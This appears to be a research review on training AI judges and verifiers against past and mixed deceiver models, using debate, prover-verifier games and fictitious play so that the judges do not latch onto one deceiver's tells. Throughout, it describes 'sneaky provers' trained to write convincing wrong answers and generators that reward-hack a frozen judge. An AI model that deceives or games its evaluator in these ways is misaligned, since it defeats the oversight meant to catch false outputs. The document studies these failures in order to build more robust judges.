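# Training AI judges against past, varied and exploiting opponents so that they do not specialize

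## What does it mean for a judge to specialize in one deceiver?

AI developers often use one model, called a judge, to score or accept another model's answers or arguments. Papers also call the judge a verifier, an evaluator or a reward model. Its scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the judge gives high scores to some false answers, this training will produce more of them. Some researchers therefore train the judge against a deceiver, a model that is rewarded when the judge accepts something false. Practice against deliberate falsehoods should make the judge harder to fool later.

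A judge specializes in one deceiver when it relies on that deceiver's tells. Any deceiver has habits, such as a turn of phrase or a frequent kind of error. A tell is a feature that marks a particular deceiver's false answers but has nothing to do with their being false. A judge that trains against a single deceiver can score very well using tells alone, then fail against another deceiver with different habits. Most proposed remedies vary the opponent by bringing back saved copies of the deceiver from earlier in training, training several deceivers at once, or adding models whose only task is to find the judge's weaknesses.

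### Debate and the prover-verifier game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called debate, in which two agents each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human or machine judge then picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The original design lets both agents defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. However, experimenters usually assign each debater a side, which forces one of them to argue for something false.

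In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had two copies of a model debate questions about short stories. The judge could not read the stories and saw only the debaters' arguments and quotations. One question was why a family was travelling together. One debater said they were missionaries and quoted a character's plan to build up a community. The other said they were after money and quoted the grandfather talking about a fortune of a hundred million dollars.

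In the prover-verifier game, the judge scores one solution at a time, with no opposing debater to point out flaws. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the game on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, prompting one large model to play two roles. The helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that the judge scored highly. The sneaky prover, which is the deceiver, earned reward for incorrect solutions that the judge scored highly. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky prover divided 1,150 by 400 and gave 3.25 instead of 2.875, then rounded up to four gallons and charged each flatmate $100. The right answer is three gallons and $75 each.

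Kirchner and colleagues want their judge to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and to reject incorrect solutions from any sneaky prover of the same model class (soundness). A judge that specializes in one sneaky prover fails the soundness requirement because it doesn't reliably reject incorrect solutions from the others.

### Why researchers update the judge, and how

The simplest arrangement is to train the judge once and then freeze it, but the graded model keeps changing. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to imitate a larger one, using a judge that scored how closely each response resembled the larger model's. With a frozen judge, the small model had found an exploit after about 300 training steps: it wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the larger model's.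 When they kept updating the judge, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) found something similar with scientific abstracts in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. They rewarded a generator whenever a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook its abstract for a real one. The reward climbed steadily, and by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters, even though the real abstracts came from medicine and biomedicine, as stated in the judge's prompt.

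In both experiments the judge separated reference text from generated text, a distinction that is easier to define than true versus false. The cause of the failure applies to both tasks, however. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that optimization moves a model's outputs away from the examples on which a fixed judge was reliable. Fixed judges do not always fail, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses one throughout. But the risk is large enough that many researchers turn to co-training, which updates the judge and deceiver in turn, each against the other. A typical cycle for a judge of truth runs as follows.

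1. The deceiver writes false answers to a batch of problems, and an honest model (or the same model in an honest role) writes true ones.
2. The judge scores them. Reinforcement learning then shifts the deceiver towards the false answers that scored highest.
3. The researchers label each answer by comparing it with the known solution, and supervised training adjusts the judge to score the true answers above the false ones.
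4. The cycle starts again with the altered deceiver and the altered judge.

Training methods differ in how often they update the judge and its opponent. Ye and colleagues update both models on every batch. Kirchner and colleagues work in long rounds, training a judge and then training the prover against it. They can end a round once the judge scores the sneaky prover's wrong solutions as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Both models restart from their original weights each round, so only the judge's training data carries anything over from earlier rounds.

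Step 3 requires somebody to know which answers are false, and Irving and colleagues objected to joint training for this reason in 2018. Their judge had to recognize handwritten digits from four or six visible pixels. They trained it on randomly chosen pixels, then held it fixed while the debaters picked pixels to show it. They wrote that training the debaters and judge together would have been a bad test of debate because "it assumes knowledge of the truth at game time", and debate is meant for questions where that knowledge is missing.

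The objection about labels is correct, and Kirchner and colleagues list the need for known answers among the limitations of their method. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) suggests a way around it. Researchers would train the judge alongside debaters on tasks with known answers, then freeze the judge and keep training the debaters on a new task. This answers the objection in part, but it again puts a frozen judge in front of an improving debater. If the judge has learned its old opponents' habits instead of how to recognize the truth, the errors will appear on the new task, and in real use nobody will have the labels to count them.

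### An example with two features

Suppose a judge trains on 1,000 true answers and 1,000 false ones, and a single deceiver wrote all the false ones. The judge can check the reasoning, which gives the right verdict on 80% of the true answers and 80% of the false ones. It can also look for a style mark, such as a stock closing phrase, that appears in 99% of the false answers and 1% of the true ones. These figures are invented, but they show why training would reward the judge more for relying on the style mark than for checking the reasoning.

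| What the judge relies on | False answers rejected | True answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning check | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 | 80% |
| Style mark, while the deceiver uses it | 990 of 1,000 | 990 of 1,000 | 99% |
| Style mark, after the deceiver drops it | 10 of 1,000 | 990 of 1,000 | 50% |

Training strongly favours the mark. Cross-entropy, a common training loss, penalizes a judge for assigning low probability to the correct label. Guessing at random gives an average loss of 0.69 per answer. The reasoning check alone lowers this to 0.50, and the mark alone lowers it to 0.06. If a judge already uses the mark, adding the reasoning check lowers the loss by only about another 0.008, assuming that the two features err independently. That is less than a twentieth of the 0.19 reduction the check would give without the mark, so the judge has much less incentive to learn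 it.

A judge that learned both features and weighed them perfectly would still return the same verdicts as a judge that used only the phrase. The phrase multiplies the odds that an answer is false by 99, and a failed reasoning check multiplies them by 4, so the phrase decides the verdict whenever the two disagree. Once the deceiver stops using the phrase, the judge that learned both features puts the chance of falsehood at about 4% for an answer that fails the reasoning check. Its accuracy falls to 50%, as does that of the judge that used only the phrase.

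The deceiver's training makes the change likely. About one in a hundred of its false answers already lack the phrase. The judge accepts these, and reinforcement learning makes accepted answers more common.

Until then the training score stays at 99%, because it compares the judge's verdicts with the labels on the current deceiver's answers, where the mark works. Testing on new questions does not help either, since the same deceiver answers them with the same closing phrase. Radhakrishnan's results have this limitation. The judge's accuracy on 500 questions kept out of training rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, while a comparison judge that saw no debates stayed near 67%, so the trained judge clearly benefited from the arguments. But the debaters in the test came from the same training run, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from evaluating arguments better and how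 much from familiarity with those debaters.

Kirchner and colleagues describe how the problem arises in their game. The helpful prover's solutions are mostly correct and the sneaky prover's mostly incorrect, so a judge can predict whether a solution is right from which prover wrote it. If the two provers write in recognizable formats, the judge can learn to recognize those formats instead of learning to check the mathematics. In early rounds, a small classifier could easily tell the two provers apart.

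Co-training might also remove the generator's tells. Bou and colleagues argue that as a generator comes to match the surface features of real examples, those features stop being informative and the judge has to find deeper ones. They have some evidence from four-digit multiplication, where a generator rewarded only by a co-trained judge's score reached 94.9% accuracy, about the same as the 93.8% of one trained with exact checking, so the judge must have learned something about arithmetic. But multiplication is a favourable case, because the answer is a bare number with little room for style. The experiment also measured how good the generator became, so it is still unclear how the judge would fare against a different one. The survey is more guarded about updating the judge, and warns that the two models may just settle on a better-hidden form of exploitation.

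### Forgetting and cycling

A judge can also fail by forgetting a skill it once had. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three kinds of response: a correct answer, a hallucinated one and an unhelpful refusal. While the graded model hallucinates, the judge learns to score hallucinations low. When the model shifts to refusals, hallucinations disappear from the judge's training data and its scores for them can drift, even though the model may well hallucinate again.

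In one run where the judge trained only on the latest responses, Ma and colleagues measured its accuracy before each of 748 updates. The mean was 89.4%, but the lowest reading was 41.4%, and six readings were worse than chance. The judge may have forgotten how to catch earlier tricks, but the dips don't prove this, because a model that had found a new trick would cause the same dip.

Cycling involves both the judge and the deceiver. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always answers the opponent's last move goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. DeepMind (2019), writing about AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, warned that an agent that forgets how to beat its earlier self can end up "chasing its tail". Similarly, a judge could learn to reject long-winded false answers, which leads the deceiver to switch to terse ones. The judge then learns to reject those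 but gets worse at catching the long ones, so the deceiver goes back to being long-winded. Each update helps against the current opponent, but after a full cycle neither model is any better. Irving and colleagues had a related worry that debaters might become honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty and then lose when it reappears by chance.

A judge can specialize without forgetting or cycling. If the deceiver in the two-feature example never drops its closing phrase, the judge scores 99% until the end of training but is useless against a deceiver that doesn't use the phrase. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) documented the equivalent in games, where agents that learned alongside each other overfitted to each other's behaviour and generalized poorly beyond it.

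Forgetting and specialization require different tests. To detect forgetting, researchers can run the judge against an old checkpoint, a saved copy of the deceiver that the judge used to catch. To detect specialization, they need a held-out deceiver, one they never used to train the judge. A judge can pass the first test and fail the second if all the old checkpoints share a tell that the held-out deceiver lacks.

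### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

Game theory has exact terms for what co-training does and where it falls short. A game is zero-sum when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Two debaters with opposite sides play such a game, and so do a judge and a deceiver if each falsehood the judge accepts earns the deceiver a point and loses the judge one. The game between the judge and the helpful prover is not zero-sum, because both gain when the judge accepts a correct solution. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. In an equilibrium, every player is using a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

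Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent could gain against a fixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, a player who always picks rock loses one point per game to an opponent who always picks paper. A player who picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, loses an average of a quarter of a point per game to the same opponent. Picking each move a third of the time is the game's only equilibrium, and it loses nothing on average to any opponent.

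The judge that relies on the closing phrase is similar to the player who always picks rock. It lets through 1% of the current deceiver's false answers, but 99% if the deceiver drops the phrase. The judge that checks the reasoning lets through 20% whether or not the deceiver uses the phrase. A deceiver could still exploit this judge by looking for errors that the check misses, but that is harder than dropping the phrase.

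Co-training pushes the judge towards a best response to the deceiver it currently faces, but low exploitability requires the judge to do well against the deceiver that best responds to it. Kirchner and colleagues build this requirement into their theory with a Stackelberg game, in which the judge commits to a strategy and the prover then plays its best response. They prove that if provers can produce any solution to any problem, an equilibrium of this game exists exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. Real language models do not meet this condition on provers, and the theory does not guarantee that training will find the equilibrium efficiently. In practice, they update the two players in turn and look for an approximate equilibrium that holds only against small changes in either player.

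## Why should training against past or mixed opponents help in theory?

A judge that best responds to its latest opponent can still be easy to exploit. The oldest remedy in game theory is fictitious play, in which each player best responds to the average of the opponent's past play. George W. Brown proposed it in 1951 as a way to compute the equilibrium of a zero-sum game. Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that the method works for any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

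In fictitious play, each player keeps a count of the opponent's past moves. Every round, each player picks the move that would have scored best against all of those moves together, then adds the opponent's new move to the count. (Brown's own version updated the players' beliefs in a slightly different order, as Berger notes in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*.) *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for games, points out that responding to the average of the opponent's past moves is the same as responding to an opponent who picks uniformly at random from its past best responses. For a judge, that means training on false answers drawn equally from all the deceiver's past checkpoints.

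### A game with three styles of deception

Suppose a deceiver can write false answers in three styles: padded, terse or full of jargon. The judge has three policies, each stricter about one style. The table gives invented figures for the share of false answers each policy rejects. All three policies accept true answers equally often.

| Judge's policy | Padded | Terse | Jargon |
|---|---|---|---|
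| Distrust length | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Distrust brevity | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Distrust jargon | 0% | 50% | 100% |

This game has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors. In its only equilibrium, each side uses each of its options a third of the time, and the judge rejects 50% of false answers whatever the deceiver does. A judge's exploitability is therefore how far its rejection rate falls below 50% against the style it handles worst.

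If each model trains only against the other's latest version, the deceiver cycles from padded answers to terse ones to jargon and back, with the judge always one step behind. Once the deceiver has responded to a judge, that judge rejects none of its answers, so exploitability stays at 50 percentage points forever. This cycle can occur only if the strategies beat one another in a loop. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define a transitive game as one in which a strategy that beats a second one also beats everything the second one beats. In such a game, one could rank deceivers by strength, and a judge that beat the strongest would beat the rest.

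Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out the exact path of fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors when both players open with the same move and break ties in a fixed order. They play one move once, the next three times, the next five times, then return to the first for seven rounds, and so on. In the deception game, the judge distrusts brevity for one round, length for three and jargon for five. The table tracks an average judge, which picks one of its past policies at random for each answer.

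| Rounds played | Rounds spent distrusting brevity, length, jargon | Rejection rate against the worst style | Exploitability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 0 | 25% | 25 |
| 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 38.9% | 11.1 |
| 36 | 8, 12, 16 | 44.4% | 5.6 |
| 225 | 65, 75, 85 | 47.8% | 2.2 |
| 900 | 280, 300, 320 | 48.9% | 1.1 |

We can check the third row with a deceiver that writes only terse answers. The one policy that penalizes brevity rejects all of them, the three that penalize length reject none, and the five that penalize jargon reject half. The average rejection rate across the nine policies is therefore 38.9%.

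Only the average improves. By round 900, the current judge has rejected jargon for 59 rounds in a row and would accept every padded answer. The training score doesn't show this, because the judge rejects exactly half of the false answers in every round.

The cycle also spends a third of its time on each policy, so a researcher who kept all of its judges and picked among them at random would do just as well here, but only because the figures happen to be symmetrical. Suppose the policy that distrusts jargon rejected 40% of padded answers instead of none. The best mixture would then distrust length about 21% of the time, brevity 33% and jargon 45%, and would reject 56% of false answers in any style. The cycle would still spend a third of its time on each policy, so picking at random among its judges would guarantee rejecting only 50% of false answers. Fictitious play would approach the better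 mixture.

None of these policies checks whether an answer is true. With the original figures, consider a fourth policy that checks the reasoning and rejects 80% of false answers in any style. Against a deceiver that only pads, the judge still does better by distrusting length, which catches every false answer. Against an even mixture of the three styles, distrusting any one of them catches only 50%, so checking the reasoning works much better. In this game, the check is the best policy whenever each style makes up less than 60% of the pool. The main theoretical reason to vary the opponent is that a tell becomes less useful when only some of the deceivers have it, while a check of the reasoning stays as useful as before. The benefit is limited, because a tell that all the deceivers shared would lose no value.

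### How slowly the average can converge

Robinson's proof works by induction on the size of the game. Roughly, if every strategy was a best response at some point in a long stretch of rounds, no strategy's running total can be far behind the leader's, because each one has led during the stretch and totals change by a limited amount per round. If some strategy was never a best response in that stretch, the players were effectively playing a smaller game without it, and the result already holds for smaller games.

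*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) derives a convergence rate from this argument. After t rounds of a game with m strategies on one side and n on the other, the gap (the sum of the two players' exploitabilities) is at most a constant times 1/t^(1/(m+n−2)). This bound shrinks very slowly for large games. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a much faster rate, 1/√t, for games of any size. The deception game is consistent with his conjecture. At rounds 9, 36, 225 and 900 the judge's exploitability is exactly 1/(3√t), so quadrupling the number of rounds halves it.

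Daskalakis and Pan disproved the conjecture with a game that resembles screening for tells. The deceiver picks one of n styles, the judge picks one to look for, and the judge wins only if they match. The gap can shrink as slowly as 1/t^(1/n), but only if someone breaks ties between equally good responses in an unhelpful way at each step. With a fixed tie-breaking rule, the same game converges at Karlin's rate, so a weaker form of the conjecture remained open for another decade. Wang refuted that form with a ten-strategy game that has no ties after the first move. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that progress in one undoes progress in the others. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then built a family of such games in which the gap shrinks as 1/t^(1/k) for any whole number k of 2 or more, and checked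 the proof by computer.

| Game | Rate at which the gap shrinks | Increase in rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1/t^(1/2) | 4 times |
| Wang, 10 strategies | 1/t^(1/3) | 8 times |
| Abernethy and colleagues, 76 strategies | 1/t^(1/8) | 256 times |
| Daskalakis and Pan, 10 strategies, worst ties | 1/t^(1/10) | 1,024 times |

Researchers designed the last three games to converge slowly, and ordinary games may converge faster. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that Karlin's rate holds for a generalized form of rock-paper-scissors, and Daskalakis and Pan's simulations of games with random payoffs suggested the same rate. But even that rate is slow for judges, because each round requires training a judge and a deceiver. Kirchner and colleagues tested judges over five rounds. After that many rounds in the three-style game, the average judge is still 20 percentage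 points from equilibrium. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer past opponents to the latest one, but it does not guarantee a robust judge within a practical number of rounds.

### From lists of strategies to trained models

A language model can't list its strategies and choose the best, as exact fictitious play requires. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) replaces the two exact steps of fictitious play with learning. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response to the opponents' average behaviour, and supervised learning trains a model of the player's own average behaviour. In the paper's poker experiments, this method converged to approximate equilibria. Theory also supports the approximation, since later versions of the convergence theorem allow inexact best responses.

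Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, built the method with two neural networks per player. One learns to beat the opponents' past behaviour, and the other imitates the player's own past best responses, so that this one network models the player's average strategy. In Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, the players approached equilibrium. In Limit Texas Hold'em, a full-sized game, they tested a player that always took the average strategy's most probable action against the three best programs of a 2014 competition. It lost between 14 and 52 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, compared with 750 thousandths for a player who always folds.

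Heinrich and Silver ran two tests in Leduc poker that bear directly on opponent pools. The imitating network normally learns from a sample of the player's whole history. When they kept only a sliding window of recent behaviour, training diverged. They also trained players only against each other's current strategies and recorded the average strategy separately. That average did not approach equilibrium either, which suggests that saving old checkpoints is not enough if no player trains against them. In a separate simulation without neural networks, they let old strategies fade from the average at a constant rate, and exploitability plateaued. They suspect that keeping only a few past strategies would have a similar effect.

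Fictitious play gives every past opponent the same weight, including useless ones. Policy-space response oracles, a method from Lanctot and colleagues, instead bases the weights on game results.

1. Each side starts with a small pool of policies. The researchers play every policy on one side against every policy on the other and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. A solver computes a mixture over each pool from the table, for example the equilibrium of the game that the table describes.
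3. Each side trains a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture.
4. The new policies join the pools, the researchers fill in the missing entries of the table, and the process repeats.

Most of the methods so far correspond to a choice of mixture in step 2. Putting all the weight on the newest finished policy gives latest-opponent training, and equal weights give fictitious play. Equilibrium weights give an older algorithm called double oracle. Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) gives past opponents more weight the more often they beat the learner.

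The deception game shows the benefit of solving the table. Suppose the deceiver's pool holds the padded and terse styles, and the judge's holds the policies that distrust length and brevity. At equilibrium, the judge distrusts length a third of the time and brevity two thirds, which rejects 67% of false answers in either style. A deceiver training against that mixture would discover jargon, which the judge rejects only 17% of the time. Solving the table again with jargon added gives a deceiver that is terse a third of the time and uses jargon otherwise. The judge's best response is to distrust jargon, which catches 83% of that deceiver's false answers. With all three options on each side, the solver gives each option a probability of exactly one third, and no new policy can improve on that mixture. Fictitious play is still a percentage point away after 900 rounds.

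This speed depends on exact best responses and on a game with few strategies. Double oracle reaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player game, but it may have to add every strategy first, and the table takes more computation to fill as it grows. Lanctot and colleagues also warn that policies trained only against an equilibrium mixture may not cope with opponents that the mixture leaves out, so they give every policy in the pool some minimum probability. A judge would need the same precaution, because it may still meet a deceiver that has no weight in the equilibrium.

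Lanctot and colleagues tested a parallel version of their method in laser tag, a two-player grid game, by pairing agents from separate training runs. Agents that had learned only alongside each other scored 34% to 72% less with agents from other runs than with their own training partners, depending on the map. For agents trained against mixtures of policies, the loss was 6% to 15%. When they trained against only the newest policy instead of the whole mixture, the loss rose on two maps (from 8% to 27% on one) but fell from 15% to 12% on the third. In Leduc poker, their method lowered exploitability faster than Heinrich and Silver's at first, but then levelled off and ended with higher exploitability, though it won more against weak fixed opponents. So the best weighting may depend on whether one expects a perfect adversary or a range of imperfect ones.

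### Turning many judges into one

The theorem covers the average of all the judges, while a developer usually wants to deploy one. Drawing a past judge at random for each answer would satisfy the theorem, but there is a better option. Suppose n judges give probabilities p₁ to pₙ that an answer is true, and a random draw would pick them with probabilities w₁ to wₙ. If the loss ℓ is a convex function of the prediction, Jensen's inequality gives

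ℓ(w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ) ≤ w₁ℓ(p₁) + … + wₙℓ(pₙ).

The left side is the loss of one judge that reports the averaged prediction, and the right side is the expected loss of a judge drawn at random. The inequality holds for every answer, so it also holds on average over the answers of any deceiver, including the worst one. For example, suppose one judge gives a false answer a 10% chance of being true and another gives it a 90% chance. Picking one of them at random has an expected cross-entropy loss of 1.20, while their average prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.69.

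The result holds only if the loss is convex in whatever is averaged, as cross-entropy and squared error are in the predicted probability. It applies to averaging the networks' predictions, not their weights. It also guarantees a benefit only for the loss, not for the final verdicts. Suppose three judges give a false answer probabilities of 40%, 40% and 90% of being correct, and a judge accepts anything above 50%. A judge drawn at random accepts the answer a third of the time, but the averaged judge, at 57%, always accepts it.

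Running every past judge on every answer also takes a lot of compute. One could train a single network to imitate their average, as Heinrich and Silver did for poker, but the guarantee then holds only as far as the imitation is accurate.

### When the deceiver's reward is not the judge's loss

Robinson's theorem also requires a zero-sum game, and co-training often isn't one. The deceiver's reward is usually the judge's score, while the judge is trained to minimize a loss. A higher score on a false answer is good for the deceiver and bad for the judge, but risk affects them differently. The deceiver's expected reward is the same whether the score is certain to be 50% or equally likely to be 10% or 90%, but the judge's expected log loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. In games that aren't zero-sum, fictitious play may never settle. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes an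 example that Lloyd Shapley found in 1964, a three-strategy variation on rock-paper-scissors.

When the true answers come from a fixed source, researchers can make the theorem apply by rewarding the deceiver with the judge's loss on false answers instead of the judge's score. The deceiver can't affect the judge's loss on true answers, so adding that loss to the deceiver's reward wouldn't change its best responses. The deceiver's reward would then equal the judge's total loss, making the game zero-sum. Fictitious play depends only on best responses, so the theorem applies even if nobody adds the extra term. This approach fails if a helpful prover is learning too, because the prover and the judge share some interests.

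### What the leader-follower theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues' theorem, which ties a leader-follower (Stackelberg) equilibrium to completeness and soundness, does not need a zero-sum game. The judge's payoff is minus its average loss on the helpful and sneaky provers' solutions. A prover's payoff is higher for any solution that fits its role (correct for the helpful one, incorrect for the sneaky one) than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it increases with the score.

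For one direction of the proof, suppose the judge scores every incorrect solution zero. The sneaky prover can't do better than submit one of them, the helpful prover already has full marks, and the judge's loss is zero, so nobody gains by changing and this is an equilibrium. For the other direction, suppose there is an equilibrium in which the judge gives some incorrect solution a score above zero. The sneaky prover could earn more by submitting that solution for that problem and keeping its other answers the same, which contradicts the equilibrium.

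That last step needs unrestricted provers, which can change their answer to one problem without affecting any other. A real model has one set of weights for all problems, and its training may never find the solution that would fool the judge. Co-training can therefore stop when the deceiver can't find an improvement, even though the judge still accepts many falsehoods that a different deceiver could write. Varied opponents address this weakness because each may find falsehoods that the others miss. The theorem doesn't show how many opponents would be enough.

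The proof also assumes that the judge can reach zero loss, meaning it can tell every correct solution from every incorrect one. A weaker judge may still have an equilibrium strategy, but that strategy need not follow the truth. In the three-style game without the reasoning check, the equilibrium judge has zero exploitability but rejects only half of the false answers, as a coin toss would. More generally, if a deceiver can make false answers match true ones in every feature the judge can read, the judge's best prediction for every answer is the overall share of true answers. No deceiver can exploit this judge, but its predictions do not help distinguish true answers from false ones.

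Whether a judge can find evidence that an answer is true depends on the subject and on the judge. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognizing a face, which people do easily but can hardly justify in words, so a written explanation would give a judge little to check. They also varied the size of the judge in their mathematics experiments. When the judge had one ten-thousandth of the prover's training compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. They could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that such a small judge may be unable to verify the solutions. If so, adding deceivers to the pool would not help, because the judge would only see more examples of a difference it cannot detect.

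## What happens when judges are trained against past deceivers?

In fictitious play, the judge responds to everything its deceivers have done so far. Kirchner and colleagues came close to this in their prover-verifier game at OpenAI by training each new judge on solutions from all the earlier rounds. Their experiment is the most detailed of its kind on a judge of right and wrong answers, but it doesn't show how much the older rounds contributed. Later experiments on reward models, guardrails and web agents directly compare training against past opponents with training against the latest one.

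### A new mixture every round

Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to a set of school mathematics problems, then split the set in half so that the judge and the provers never trained on the same problem. In round 0, the judge trained on solutions from a base prover, which had no training in deception and made ordinary mistakes. The prover then trained against this judge in both helpful and sneaky roles. In round 1, solutions from the trained prover replaced some of the base prover's in the judge's data. Each later round added solutions from one more prover, with equal shares from all past rounds.

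Every prover contributed as many correct solutions as incorrect ones. The number of solutions per problem and the amount of judge training stayed the same in every round, and the judge restarted from its original weights each time. A round-4 judge therefore received no more training than a round-0 judge, so any extra robustness had to come from the content of the solutions.

The judge learned from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. If V is the judge's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the loss for a pair is

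−ln σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two solutions score equally, 0.13 when the correct one scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Adding the same amount to both scores would not change this loss, so a small penalty on the square of each score keeps the scores centred on zero.

Balancing correct and incorrect solutions removes one shortcut for the judge. If the round-2 prover were right most of the time, for example, a judge could give high scores to anything in that prover's style. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each round, knowing the round doesn't help the judge, though knowing the prover's role still does.

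Only the judge trained against past opponents, while the prover always faced the current judge. This setup suits a leader-follower game, but Robinson's convergence theorem does not cover it.

### Fresh attacks on each judge

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps before its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. But the two provers were a single model with two prompts, so training in the helpful role may have slowed the sneaky prover. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers that had no helpful role, and counted the steps each needed to fool the judge from a given round.

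The attackers were trained with three different rewards: the original training reward, an alternative that puts being wrong ahead of being convincing, and the judge's score alone. With either of the first two, an attack counted as successful when 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. With the judge's score alone, it counted as successful when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

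The results depended heavily on the judge's size, measured by the compute used in its pretraining.

| Judge's size relative to the prover | Result over the rounds |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable training and weak provers |
| One thousandth | Harder to fool over time, but still exploitable until round 4 |
| One hundredth | No successful attack within 8,000 steps after round 0 |
| Equal | No gain in robustness |

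When the judge was one thousandth of the prover's size, only attackers using the original reward or the judge's score alone succeeded until round 4. The failure when the judge and prover were the same size is more surprising. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a judge that resembles it, though they also say badly chosen settings could be the cause.

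These step counts measure how hard it is to find an exploit, not exploitability itself. A judge that withstands 8,000 steps might fail completely after 20,000. The attackers also came from the same model family as the provers used in training, so the two may have shared some tendencies.

In a further test, Kirchner and colleagues took equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each round's helpful prover and checked whether the solution the judge scored highest was correct. It was correct more often in later rounds. Since the helpful prover wrote every solution, the judge could not succeed by spotting the sneaky role. However, each judge scored solutions from its own round's prover, so part of the improvement may have come from the provers writing more clearly.

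The errors that fooled the judges also changed. One problem asked how many of 120 glasses of lemonade were left after a boy had sold 60%. Early in round 1, a wrong solution with a high score included a discussion of what the word "lemonade" suggests and speculation about the seller's relatives. By round 3, a wrong solution's only flaw could be one bad division, as in the painting problem described earlier. When GPT-4 graded the sneaky solutions piece by piece, the average validity score rose over the rounds, but the worst piece still scored very low.

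Some crude errors still survived. Another high-scoring solution from late in round 3 assigned 11 days to November and calculated 28 minus 11 as 14. A judge that reliably checked arithmetic would have caught the subtraction error.

### Could the judge recognize the sneaky prover by its style?

Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to guess whether a solution was written in the helpful or the sneaky role, and repeated this for prover checkpoints 400 training steps apart. They measured its success by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen sneaky solution as more likely to be sneaky than a randomly chosen helpful one. This probability is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for one that guesses at random.

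The classifier scored close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed close to 0.5 throughout the last. A plausible explanation is that training the judge eliminated the easy tells. Once the judge has learned to mark down a sneaky format, the next sneaky prover has to avoid that format to score well, and the old examples in the mixture keep later provers from going back to it. The test can't rule out subtler tells, though, because a judge may notice patterns that a very small classifier misses.

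With the alternative reward, which puts being wrong first, the two roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout training. Robustness, measured by the number of steps the sneaky prover needed, fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise only from round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly settled into distinct styles, which the judge could rely on. This fits the theory of specialization well, but the comparison was not entirely fair, because they had tuned the mixture of past provers for the original reward and reused it for the alternative. They acknowledge that the alternative might have needed other settings or more rounds.

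In another experiment, a single prover with no assigned role earned the judge's score whether its solution was right or wrong. The judge trained on both right and wrong solutions from that prover, using checkpoints from throughout each round. The prover generally took longer with each round to drift into high-scoring wrong answers. But the judges became more robust to separate attackers with role-based rewards only in some cases. So even when there were no roles to recognize, a judge that got better at resisting its training opponent did not always get better at resisting others.

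### A translator in place of the prover

Training provers to write solutions that a judge can check made them less accurate than training them for correct answers alone. To avoid this loss of accuracy, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, divided the prover's job between two models. A solver trains only to get the right answer. A faithful translator then rewrites the solution so that the judge can check it, without changing the answer. The deceiver is a sneaky translator, which knows the right answer and argues for a different one.

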